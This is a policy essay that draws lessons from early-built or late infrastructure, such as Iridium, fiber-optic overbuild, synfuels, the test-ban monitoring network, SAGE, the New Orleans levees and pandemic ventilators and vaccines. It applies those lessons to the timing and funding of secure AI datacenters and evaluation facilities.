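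Iridium's service began in November 1998. The phone was the size of a brick, cost about $3,000 and did not work indoors. By the summer of 1999 Iridium had 55,000 customers, about 4 percent of the forecast, according to NYU Stern's *Iridium* (2002). The company filed for bankruptcy that August, after its backers had invested about $5 billion.

Iridium's satellites worked, but its planners had underestimated ordinary mobile phones. In 1985 AT&T forecast up to 30 million American cellular subscribers by 2000. By 1995 some forecasts for 2000 exceeded 100 million. Iridium had not yet launched a satellite, so the higher forecasts came early enough to affect its decision. But the company could not just build a smaller network, because each satellite covered only 1/66 of the globe and was of little use without the others. Dan Colussy, an aviation executive who later led the company's buyout, said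 in Air & Space Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium* that the business plan was fixed 12 years before the system opened.

Colussy's group bought the network in 2000 for $25 million, or half a cent for every dollar invested, though FlightGlobal gave the price as $6.5 million. Before the sale, Motorola had threatened to let the satellites fall back to Earth, and its engineers had already uploaded the software to bring them down.

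The Department of Defense made Iridium's rescue possible. It had already bought about 800 handsets and paid for a secure ground station in Hawaii (Jackson, *Iridium halts service; feds seek alternatives*, 2000). In December 2000 it signed a two-year, $72 million contract for 20,000 government users (TerraDaily, *US Defense Rescues Iridium From Fiery Death*, 2000). The contract was worth nearly three times what the new owners had paid for the whole network. American troops later used the phones in Iraq and Afghanistan.

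Government use of Iridium has lasted. In September 2019 the US Space Force signed a seven-year contract worth $738.5 million, according to Iridium (2025). The company had by then replaced its original satellites. GovCon Wire reported 124,000 government subscribers in the autumn of 2025, down from 141,000 a year earlier.

This second use was partly foreseeable, because the original plan included the government as a major customer and soldiers often work where there are no phone towers. But the later success shows only that the network was worth buying for $25 million, which doesn't justify the original investment of $5 billion.

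### Fiber for traffic that did not come

In the late 1990s, telephone and Internet companies laid huge amounts of long-distance fiber-optic cable. Many people in the industry believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. A 1998 US Department of Commerce report gave the doubling time as 100 days, but the only source for that figure was a phone interview (TaoSecurity, *Words Matter*, 2003). The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, found that traffic was doubling about once a year (Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*).

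Over four years, traffic would grow by a factor of about 25,000 if it doubled every 100 days, and by a factor of 16 if it doubled every year.

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of fiber in American long-distance networks grew fivefold, and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand, including phone calls and private business lines, grew only about fourfold, so the share of potential capacity in use fell by a factor of about 125. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) says that the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic.

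Even a company with a sound demand forecast could fail. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, assumed that traffic would double each year, which was about right. But it also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fiber, ships and permits. Many rivals, encouraged by the myth that traffic was growing much faster, did get them, and Global Crossing ended up in a crowded market.

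Shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses, and later buyers got the cables cheaply. One transatlantic cable that cost $850 million to build sold for $18 million, about 2 percent of the construction cost. Running it cost about $10 million a year. The new owner could therefore charge much less than the original one and still make a profit, which helped companies that needed cheap data transmission.

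The surplus could not disappear quickly. If demand had doubled every year from 2001 and nobody had added capacity, the share in use would have taken about seven years to return to its 1997 level. Odlyzko predicted at the time, in *Internet growth myths*, that the market would take a long time to absorb the extra fiber.

Odlyzko, replying to *Dave Taht's question about all the redundant fiber*, had no firm figures from the carriers but thought they had never used much of the fiber from around 2000 because better fiber came on the market. Carriers commonly buried four conduits and put fiber in only one, and at least some later pushed newer fiber through the empty ones. The early digging was therefore useful even where the original fiber went unused, which supports the case for constructing a flexible building early and leaving its interior until later.

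### Synthetic fuel: a mistake, or insurance?

In 1980, after two oil shocks in about six years, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. Supporters expected oil to stay scarce and become more expensive. The law set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It allotted $88 billion, of which slightly less than $20 billion was available immediately, according to *The Death of Synfuels*, a 1986 article in Resources by the economist Hans Landsberg.

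The targets were unrealistic from the start. A plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and nobody had built one. Meeting the 1987 target would have meant building ten within seven years, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion.

Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and private companies pulled out. At the start of 1983, only two major plants were under construction, both begun before the Synthetic Fuels Corporation existed (Resources' *Synfuels*). Together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels of oil a day, about 6 percent of the 1987 target. Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984, and the corporation closed on April 18, 1986, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. Under the original law, it would have lasted until at least September 1992.

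The larger plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, turned coal into gas. It cost about $2 billion and opened in 1984, when the gas shortage it was meant to relieve had already eased. In Reason's *Solyndra Precedent*, a former member of the team that oversaw the plant's development says the shortage eased because the government had lifted a cap on gas prices. *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the plant met its production criteria but that energy prices were too low to make it economical. In August 1985 its private owners left and defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan that the Department of Energy had guaranteed. The department took over the plant, and taxpayers had to cover whatever the department could not recover.

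The public's losses depended heavily on the form of support. The government had also promised a shale plant in Colorado up to $400 million in price support, but only for fuel the plant produced. Technical faults kept the plant from working, so the government paid nothing under the guarantee while the faults lasted. The Great Plains loan exposed taxpayers to losses even though that plant worked.

Landsberg described the corporation as "national energy insurance". If it was insurance, the fall in oil prices doesn't prove that buying it was a mistake, because it was reasonable in 1980 to fear another oil shock. Ralph Bayre, the Treasury official who monitored the surviving projects, similarly told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that they had developed technologies that "would be very useful if we needed them."

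But the program was weak insurance against a sudden oil shortage. If oil had run short in 1987, the two plants would have met at most 6 percent of the target, and one of them did not work. The country would have known more about the technology, but it would still have needed years to build more plants.

Landsberg thought that Congress should have made learning the main goal, and that production targets had distorted the whole effort. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, which was much more critical of the program, similarly objected to "huge, premature investments" in unproved commercial plants. A better program might have looked more like Cool Water, a smaller project in California that opened in 1984 and successfully turned coal into gas to generate electricity. Its price guarantee was $120 million, less than half the plant's cost.

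A few such plants would have been reasonable insurance, but trying to create a whole industry in seven years was a mistake. Fortunately, Congress stopped before spending most of the $88 billion.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (CTBT), adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so the signatories had to start building it in advance.

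Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) knew ratification might be slow, so they provided for a special conference if the treaty was not in force after three years. By May 1999 only 18 of the 44 countries whose ratification was required had ratified it. Parachini and Birmingham (1999) judged in *The CTBT Special Conference on Entry into Force* that the treaty was unlikely to take effect soon and might never do so. In 2026 nine of the required ratifications were still missing, including the United States'.

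Construction went ahead anyway. When complete, the network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground and sea, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material. The CTBTO runs the network, and 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating by February 2026 (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

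The need for the network did not depend on the treaty. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, when the network was about 60 percent operational. According to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station in Canada detected a radioactive gas that confirmed it was nuclear. The network also detected North Korea's five other declared tests.

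The treaty's monitoring system gained a second use after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 230,000 people. The stations that detect underground explosions also detect earthquakes, so the organization began sharing their data with tsunami warning centers. By December 2025 it had agreements with 23 centers in 22 countries, and its data can arrive up to three minutes earlier than data from some other sources (CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*). Ola Dahlman, who had led much of the technical work, wrote in 2006 that the designers built the system only to verify the treaty (IAEA's *CTBT*).

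Dahlman also reported that the network had proved harder, slower and more expensive to build than expected. The plan at that time was to finish nearly all the stations by the end of 2007, which he called somewhat optimistic. In June 2025, 94 percent were in place.

Running the network has cost far more than installing it. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the organization's total budgets from 1997 to 2025 at about $3.1 billion, of which about $558 million went on installing and upgrading stations. The 2025 budget was $139 million, equal to a quarter of the total for installing and upgrading stations. Governments have to keep paying, and some have fallen behind. In August 2026 the EU urged those governments to pay what they owed and expressed concern about a flat budget (The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial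 pressure mounts on inspections* (2026)).

The missing ratifications also limit verification. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. Investigating smaller ones may require a site visit, but inspectors cannot demand access until the treaty is in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small test in June 2020. The available data are inconclusive, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody can send inspectors to settle the matter. In November about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia (Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026)).

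A well-equipped AI testing center with no legal right to examine models could end up in the same position.

### Why some assets kept their value

| Project | Cost | What it was worth afterward | Later use | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium | About $5 billion | Sold for about 0.5 percent of its cost | Phones for soldiers and people in remote places | Motorola, its partners and lenders |
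| Long-distance fiber | $850 million for one transatlantic cable | That cable sold for about 2 percent of its cost | Later Internet traffic, some of it through spare conduits | Shareholders and lenders |
| Great Plains gas plant | About $2 billion | It worked, but could not compete at 1985 prices | Technical knowledge | Mainly taxpayers |
| Test ban network | About $3.1 billion, including 29 years of operation | Still in daily use | Tsunami warning | No comparable loss, but governments pay every year |

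These cases show how early building can go wrong or pay off, but not how often either happens. They are well known because their outcomes were striking, while a building that stands half empty for two years and then fills up rarely becomes a case study. The table therefore can't be used to predict that an unneeded datacenter would sell for 2 percent of its cost, or that it would find a second use.

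Quicker alternatives overtook both Iridium and Great Plains. Mobile phone companies put up towers while Motorola was still designing satellites, and a change in price rules eased the gas shortage before the Great Plains plant opened. The same could happen to an isolated test site if better network settings and monitoring turn out to contain dangerous models well enough. Builders should check both the forecast and the alternatives at each stage.

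It also matters whether a project is useful before it is finished. The test ban network detected a nuclear explosion when it was only 60 percent complete. Iridium needed nearly all its satellites before it could sell its main service, so its backers had to spend billions before they learned whether customers would buy it.

Government test compute resembles the monitoring network because even a few chips can run some tests. A secure evaluation facility can also open with a few rooms and expand. An SL5 datacenter is closer to Iridium, since one unprotected cable or poorly vetted employee could defeat the rest of the security, though a partly finished site could still stop weaker attackers.

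### How much of an AI facility could be saved?

All three kinds of AI facility contain chips, which lose value much faster than buildings or fiber. Suppose a $30 billion datacenter includes $20 billion of chips. If the chips lose 30 percent of their value each year and everything else loses 5 percent, the site will be worth about $11 billion after five idle years, with the chips accounting for nearly 90 percent of the loss. Government test compute would lose a larger share of its value because it is mostly chips. An evaluation facility would probably lose a smaller share, since more of its value is in its rooms and trained staff.

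The facilities also differ in how easily others could reuse them. Other agencies can take over spare government computers and secure rooms. The specialized parts of an SL5 datacenter, such as its radio shielding, would be worth little to a commercial buyer, though intelligence agencies might value them more.

Resale value depends heavily on why the original need disappeared. If AI keeps booming but theft turns out to be less dangerous than feared, companies will still want the chips and the power. If demand for AI collapses, many owners will try to sell datacenters at once, as happened with fiber. If the $30 billion site sold for 2 percent of its cost, it would bring in only $600 million. A planner who expects to recover half the money in the first case shouldn't assume the same in the second.

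A second use is also more dependable if the second user is involved early. The Pentagon already owned Iridium handsets and a secure ground station when the company failed, so it knew what it would lose. A government building a secure datacenter could let a defense or intelligence agency run some of its own work there from the start. That agency would then have a reason to keep the site open if the original need never arose.

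## What happened to infrastructure that came too late?

In three American cases, officials saw a danger years ahead and started work, but didn't have the right protection in time. The SAGE air defense network was designed to stop bombers, but by the time it was finished, missiles had become the main threat. The hurricane defenses of New Orleans were unfinished when Katrina struck, 40 years after Congress authorized them. A program to stockpile cheap ventilators had delivered none when COVID-19 arrived. COVID-19 vaccines came much faster, largely because governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

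### An air defense network overtaken by missiles

On September 3, 1949, an American aircraft landed in Alaska with air samples so radioactive that only an atomic explosion could explain them, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and its bombers might soon be able to reach American cities. American crews still tracked aircraft by hand, which the Air Force thought would be far too slow in an attack.

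Work on a computerized replacement began in 1951. It became SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network that combined reports from hundreds of radars and helped operators direct fighters and missiles toward intruders. In 1952 a group of scientists recommended having computerized centers ready by 1954, according to Military Wiki. The first ones opened in 1958. Most accounts say the full network was complete in 1963, though Chicago Boyz's *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse* gives 1962.

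Much of the delay probably came from having to invent the technology. Each SAGE center used more than 49,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 250 tons and drew three megawatts of power, according to the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). The whole system cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* says it cost more than the Manhattan Project.

In October 1957, before the first SAGE center opened, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. SAGE could not stop such rockets. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by the time SAGE was fully operational, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.

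No bombers attacked during the years without SAGE, so the delay did no visible harm. The main loss was the $8 billion the country spent on protection that mattered less than planners had expected. If SAGE had opened in 1954, it would have had several useful years before missiles became the main threat. It still had some value afterward because the Soviet Union kept its bombers, and the network ran until 1984. But Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, argues that attackers could easily have jammed its radars, though this was never tested in war.

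SAGE's most lasting benefits were to computing. It was one of the first computer networks to cover a large area, and its operators selected aircraft on a screen with a light gun, decades before most people used a mouse. Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* adds that SAGE influenced J.C.R. Licklider, whose ideas helped lead to the internet. A smaller research program might have produced many of these benefits for much less than $8 billion.

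### Forty years of work on New Orleans' levees

Congress authorized the New Orleans hurricane protection project in 1965, the year Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city. The Army Corps of Engineers expected to finish in 1978 at a cost of $85 million. *Army Corps of Engineers* (Mittal, 2005), testimony by an official of the congressional watchdog GAO, describes how the project departed from that plan.

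The Corps had two designs to choose from. One combined fairly low levees with gates to keep storm surges out of Lake Pontchartrain, north of the city. The other had no gates and much higher levees. The Corps chose the gates because it thought they would be cheaper and quicker to build.

Weak foundations and disputes over land slowed the work. By 1976 the project was 13 years behind schedule, according to GAO's *Cost, Schedule, And Performance Problems Of The Lake Pontchartrain And Vicinity* (1976). The next year a court stopped work on the gates until the Corps revised its study of their environmental effects. In the mid-1980s the Corps abandoned the gates and adopted the higher levees it had rejected two decades earlier.

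Federal funding then fell from $15–20 million a year in the late 1990s to $5–7 million by 2005, when about $70 million of the federal share was still to come. Providing the rest at $6 million a year would have taken almost 12 years. The Corps said it could have used $20 million in fiscal 2006. At that rate, it would have taken three and a half years.

Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, flooding much of New Orleans and killing more than 1,000 people across the region. Different parts of the city's hurricane protection project were between 60 and 90 percent complete, and the Army Corps of Engineers expected to finish it in 2015.

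The floodwalls that broke along the city's drainage canals were already complete, so the delay alone does not explain the disaster. Early investigations found several causes of failure across the system, including weak soil, seepage, and erosion by water that flowed over the top. Mittal told senators that it was too early to say whether the unfinished work had contributed to the flooding. Finishing on time would have closed gaps and raised levees that had sunk, but it would not have strengthened walls that were too weak.

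Officials had also been slow to consider larger storms. The project was meant to withstand roughly a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane, the middle category on a five-category scale. A full study of stronger protection would have cost about $8 million and taken at least five years. By March 2005 the Corps had set aside $79,000 to plan that study.

Even after the disaster, New Orleans didn't get the protection Congress had originally promised. The Lens' *New Orleans’ flood protection system* (2014) reports that the rebuilt system was stronger than ever, but Congress had told the Corps to build it to a lower standard than the 1965 law required.

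### The ventilators that never reached the stockpile

In 2006 the US Department of Health and Human Services created BARDA, an office to prepare medical supplies for pandemics and attacks. Within about a year, BARDA estimated that even a moderate flu pandemic would require 70,000 more ventilators, according to a New York Times story reposted in *Project Aura*. Hospital ventilators were expensive and needed trained operators, so in 2008 BARDA began looking for a company to design a simple portable ventilator, ideally one that would cost less than $2,000.

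BARDA received only a couple of bids. In September 2010 it signed a $6.4 million contract with Newport Medical Instruments, a small company in California. Newport planned to apply for approval to sell the ventilator in September 2013, according to MassDevice. But in 2012 a much larger company, Covidien, bought Newport. ProPublica's *Taxpayers Paid Millions to Design a Low-Cost Ventilator for a Pandemic* reports that Covidien left the lead designer to finish the project without any staff, and then asked for more money. BARDA added almost $2 million, but the project ended in 2014 without a single ventilator.

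BARDA then paid Philips $13.8 million to help design another model. Regulators cleared it in July 2019, and in September the government ordered 10,000 at $3,280 each. The contract gave Philips until September 2022 to deliver them all. When COVID-19 reached the United States a few months after the order, the stockpile had none of them, while Philips was selling more expensive versions of the same machine around the world.

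In early 2020 the government asked Philips to hurry. Philips replied that the cheap model would need time-consuming trial runs, so it would be faster to keep making the models already in production. In April the government agreed to pay $646.7 million for 43,000 of the more expensive ventilators, according to ProPublica's *A Company Promised Cheap Ventilators to the Government, Never Delivered*. At the earlier price, 43,000 of the cheap model would have cost about $141 million. Part of the roughly $500 million difference was for a more capable machine, not the delay. It is unclear how many patients died because they couldn't get a ventilator.

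People disagree about what went wrong. ProMarket's *The Danger of No Antitrust Enforcement* blames the merger and argues that Covidien bought Newport to increase its market power. Medtronic, which later bought Covidien, says that Newport's design could not have met the government's requirements or price. The price was ambitious, since ventilators then cost around $10,000, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Did an 8-Year-Old Merger Cause Today’s Ventilator Shortage?*. But Philips later agreed to sell a similar machine for about a third of that amount.

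*What went wrong with the ventilator stockpile?* (Crawford, 2020) asks why the government relied on one small supplier for something so important. A program with a single supplier can lose years if that company is sold or its design fails. A second contract the size of Newport's would have cost about 1 percent of what the government agreed to pay Philips in April 2020.

More than 2,000 ventilators already in the stockpile were unusable because a maintenance contract had lapsed, according to The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020).

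Officials had reason to be cautious about buying more ventilators. Lewis Rubinson, a doctor who had worked on the early studies, told ProPublica that if the government had bought a million and never needed them, reporters would be writing about "the boondoggle."

### Buying vaccine factories before the trials ended

Vaccine makers usually wait for a successful trial before they build large factories, because most vaccines fail. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) puts the resulting gap between approval and large-scale vaccination at six months or more. In 2020 several governments shortened this gap by paying companies to build factories and make doses while the trials were still running. Economists call this investing "at risk," because the money is lost if the vaccine fails.

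Castillo and colleagues estimated that enough capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 for each yearly course (all the doses one person needs). Governments were paying $6 to $40 per course. The estimate assumes that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month, counting lost health and education as well as lost output. If the harm were a tenth as large, the capacity would still have been worth far more than its price.

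That $5,800 is an average, and extra capacity was worth less. Adding another billion courses a year would have been worth $989 per course if the new factories opened in April 2021, and $576 if they opened in July. A three-month delay would have cut the value by about 40 percent.

Private companies had little reason to move that fast. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, describe a company contracted to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but delivering in a month requires 12 times as much factory capacity. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay for dedicated capacity rather than only for a number of doses. The EU contracted with AstraZeneca for 300 million doses by a set date and received only a third of them on time.

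#### Why pay for several vaccines at once?

Nobody knew which vaccines would work. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, developed a method for choosing how many to support. Athey and colleagues list the estimated chances of success:

| Number of vaccines supported | Chance that at least one works | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 28.8 points |
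| 2 | 48.4% | 19.6 points |
| 5 | 70.8% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 82.1% | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 87.3% | 0.2 points |

Another vaccine is worth supporting if

increase in the chance of success × value of having a vaccine sooner > cost of its factories.

Athey and colleagues estimate that building vaccine factories before knowing which vaccines would work sped up global vaccination by three months, which was worth about $3 trillion. A baseline assumption in this research is that capacity costs $10 per yearly course, so factories for 3.2 billion courses would cost $32 billion. Supporting only the best candidate gives an expected net gain of about $830 billion. Supporting five costs $160 billion but raises the expected net gain to almost $2 trillion, even though most of the five will probably fail. A tenth candidate is still worth its $32 billion cost, because it raises the chance of at least one success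 by 1.4 percentage points, which is worth $42 billion. By the twentieth, the added benefit falls to $6 billion, less than the cost of the factories.

This is a rough calculation. Ahuja and colleagues used a fuller model, which also calculates how much capacity to buy for each vaccine, and concluded that the United States should have supported 27 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, the American program, spent $18 billion on six.

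The best set of candidates depends on how likely each is to succeed and on whether they would fail for the same reason. A second vaccine of the same type may fail for the same reason as the first, so it adds less protection than a different type. In AI security, a government could likewise support chips that isolate their memory from the host computer, as well as the workaround of allowing only a few verified programs. A flaw in the chip design would then be less likely to stop both approaches.

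#### Where the vaccine effort fell short

A reserved factory can still fail. Since 2012, the American government had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a Baltimore plant ready for a pandemic. In 2020, the government reserved the plant's production for COVID-19 vaccines. In early 2021, workers there contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, and production stopped for about three months. Americans could still get vaccinated because the government had also backed other vaccines, made elsewhere.

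Poorer countries waited much longer for vaccines. COVAX, the international program to supply those countries, also invested at risk, but it did not raise the $6.4 billion it needed for manufacturing by the end of 2020, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. By June 2022, only 13 percent of people in low-income countries had completed their first course of vaccination.

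Spending on vaccine factories was also easier to justify than spending on AI facilities. By the time governments paid for the factories, the pandemic was already doing enormous harm, and the main uncertainty was which vaccine would work. A government that builds a secure datacenter doesn't know whether or when it will need one.

### How late do large projects usually run?

The economist Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues have collected records of thousands of large projects. The next table combines delays from *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) with newer cost figures from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026). Both sources compare actual results with the estimates at the time of the decision to build, and the costs exclude inflation.

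| Project type | Share finished late | Average delay | What a four-year plan becomes | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 22% | 0% | 4.0 years | 1% |
| Power transmission | 12% | 8% | 4.3 years | 8% |
| Roads | 71% | 20% | 4.8 years | 15% |
| Wind power | 64% | 22% | 4.9 years | 12% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 76% | 36% | 5.4 years | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 80% | 42% | 5.7 years | 75% |
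| Rail | 80% | 48% | 5.9 years | 39% |
| Nuclear power | 93% | 65% | 6.6 years | 120% |

The true record may be worse, because organizations that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than most.

Neither study has a category for secure datacenters. The closest are probably buildings, defense and IT, which ran over budget by averages of 58, 52 and 73 percent. There is less evidence on their delays. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that public-sector IT projects took 24 percent longer than planned on average. The worst cases matter more. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that the worst sixth of IT projects ran over budget by an average of 200 percent and over schedule by almost 70 percent.

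Flyvbjerg and colleagues think modularity is the main difference between good and bad project types. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders improve with practice and one bad panel does little harm. A nuclear plant is closer to a one-off. But solar farms are also simpler and less dangerous than nuclear plants, so modularity may not explain the whole difference.

An ordinary datacenter is much like the modular projects because its racks are similar, but the first SL5 site would be much closer to a one-off. Until someone has finished a few such sites, it seems reasonable to add about 40 percent to a builder's estimate, which is roughly the average delay for dams. A four-year lead time then becomes about five years and seven months.

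Allowing for the average delay is not enough when a late facility is worthless. A dam's budget needs an extra 34 percent to have an even chance of being enough, and an extra 104 percent to have an 80 percent chance. Builders' own safety margins can be far too small. Planners of the Niagara Tunnel in Canada allowed 36 weeks for delays to its tunneling contract, which was meant to give 90 percent certainty, but the project finished 42 months late.

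These figures are especially bad news for plans that wait for a signal. In the earlier worked example, a government that prepared but left itself no spare time could accept at most a 5.5 percent chance of failure when the stakes were high. Even power transmission, the most punctual type in the table, finished late 12 percent of the time. A planner can allow for this by requiring that

planned work after the signal ≤ warning time ÷ (1 + expected delay).

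With two years of warning and an expected delay of 42 percent, the plan should leave no more than about 17 months of work.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier attribute most overruns to optimism and politics. Planners believe their own best case, or understate the time and cost so that a project gets approved. Bad weather and difficult ground do cause overruns, but they affect so many projects that a realistic estimate should already allow for them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend starting from the record of similar projects, having independent reviewers check the estimate, and holding forecasters responsible for its accuracy.

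### Three causes of lateness

The US ventilator program started late. BARDA saw the need for ventilators by about 2007 but didn't sign a contract until 2010, and the government placed its first large order for the new machines only months before the pandemic. Governments can avoid such delays by paying for the slowest steps before the need is certain, as they did with vaccine factories.

New Orleans started its flood defenses promptly but still hadn't finished them after 40 years, so an earlier start would have helped less than steadier progress. Builders can settle legal and design disputes before construction, secure several years of funding at once, and use repeated parts where possible. Backup suppliers protect against a company that fails or loses interest. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn against cutting planning to save time, because hurried planning slows construction.

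SAGE's planners prepared for bombers, but the threat shifted to missiles during construction. More money or crews late in the project would not have enabled it to stop missiles. The remedy is to reassess the threat before each large payment and to favor parts that would be useful against several threats. For an SL5 site, that includes checking whether the design would also contain a hostile AI model.

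The remedies for the first and third causes can conflict, because an earlier start leaves more time for the threat to change before the facility opens. Building in stages reduces this problem if the threat-specific parts are built last.

None of these remedies would have prevented the failures of the finished floodwalls in New Orleans, the contaminated vaccine or the broken ventilators in the stockpile. Preventing such failures takes inspection, maintenance and realistic tests. An SL5 site should have to withstand a long series of attacks by skilled outside teams before any company moves its most dangerous model there, and the schedule should include time to fix the weaknesses they find.

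## Who should pay, and how should money be split between early and late scenarios?

Governments should probably pay much of the extra cost of slow safety facilities, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the company that builds them. Early scenarios should get a larger share of the money than their probability alone would justify, because others will have less time to prepare for them. But a facility that takes five years to build can't help in the very earliest scenarios, so the money for those should go to quick measures. Construction funding should be used to prepare for scenarios in the 2030s.

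### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Cotton-Barratt argues that because we don't know whether solving the problem would take ten researchers or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. One more researcher therefore raises the chance of success ten times as much in a project that will have 100 people as in one that will have 1,000.

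In the first model,

value of early work ÷ value of late work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × neglect ratio.

The probability ratio is the chance of early AI divided by the chance of late AI. The relevance ratio compares how useful today's work would be in each case. Today's work is usually more useful for early AI, because people have a better idea of what it will need. The neglect ratio is the total work that the late problem will eventually receive divided by the total for the early one.

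Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The medians multiply to 3.3, so early work was worth about three times as much as late work, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work. Someone who raises the total effort by 1 percent today leaves it 1 percent higher permanently, so the ratio depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. The ratio is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work.

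The models differ on what happens to today's contribution if AI comes late. In the first, decades of later work far outweigh it, while in the second it grows along with the field. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between them and drew only a weak conclusion in favor of more early work. The inputs were also very uncertain. Estimates of the neglect ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, which moves the first model's result from about 0.5 to 10.

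A building project is closer to the first model, because one secure datacenter doesn't produce others the way a researcher trains students. A prototype or shared technical standard is closer to the second, because the engineers who work on it can go on to build more.

Neither model allows for lead time. A facility has no relevance if AI arrives before it opens. That hardly mattered in 2015, when "early" meant within 20 years, but it matters now. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving at 20 percent before 2031, 30 percent between 2031 and 2038, and 50 percent after that. A facility that takes five years to build, started in 2026, is worth nothing if AI arrives in the first period. Suppose that late scenarios will receive three times as much spending as middle ones, and that the facility is equally relevant to both. The middle period is 0.6 times as likely as the late one, so the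 first model favors it by a factor of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The neglect argument therefore supports building for the earliest scenarios in which the facility would open in time.

### How much should go to early scenarios?

Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns also implies a rule for dividing a budget. If money is equally useful in both cases, everyone's combined spending should be in proportion to the probabilities. A funder should therefore spend

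early spending = probability of early AI × everyone's total spending − what others will spend on early AI.

A probability ratio of 0.22 means early AI has an 18 percent chance and late AI 82 percent, leaving aside the chance of neither. Suppose other people will spend $9 billion on early scenarios and $90 billion on late ones. A foundation with $1 billion should put all of it into early scenarios, because they would still get only 10 percent of total spending, which is less than 18 percent. A government with $50 billion should put about $18 billion, or 36 percent of its budget, into early scenarios. That would bring early spending to $27 billion out of $149 billion, or 18 percent.

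The right split depends on who is making it. Ord, in the Forethought essay on broad timelines, urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early AI, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting on it too heavily. Both could be true if there are few specialists and governments have barely started to hedge.

### Money and skilled people suit different dates

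Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the idea that early scenarios offer the best opportunities. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison excludes the probability of each scenario by design, so a planner still has to multiply the results by those probabilities.

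Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the world that survives is likely to go well. Two researchers estimated that this value is 30 to 50 percent higher if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because the more sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They also estimated that it is 55 to 90 percent higher in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because they expect China's government to have more influence by 2045. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

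Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because new organizations and large projects need time before they can use much money, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by 2027. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For work on other problems, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favors even later dates.

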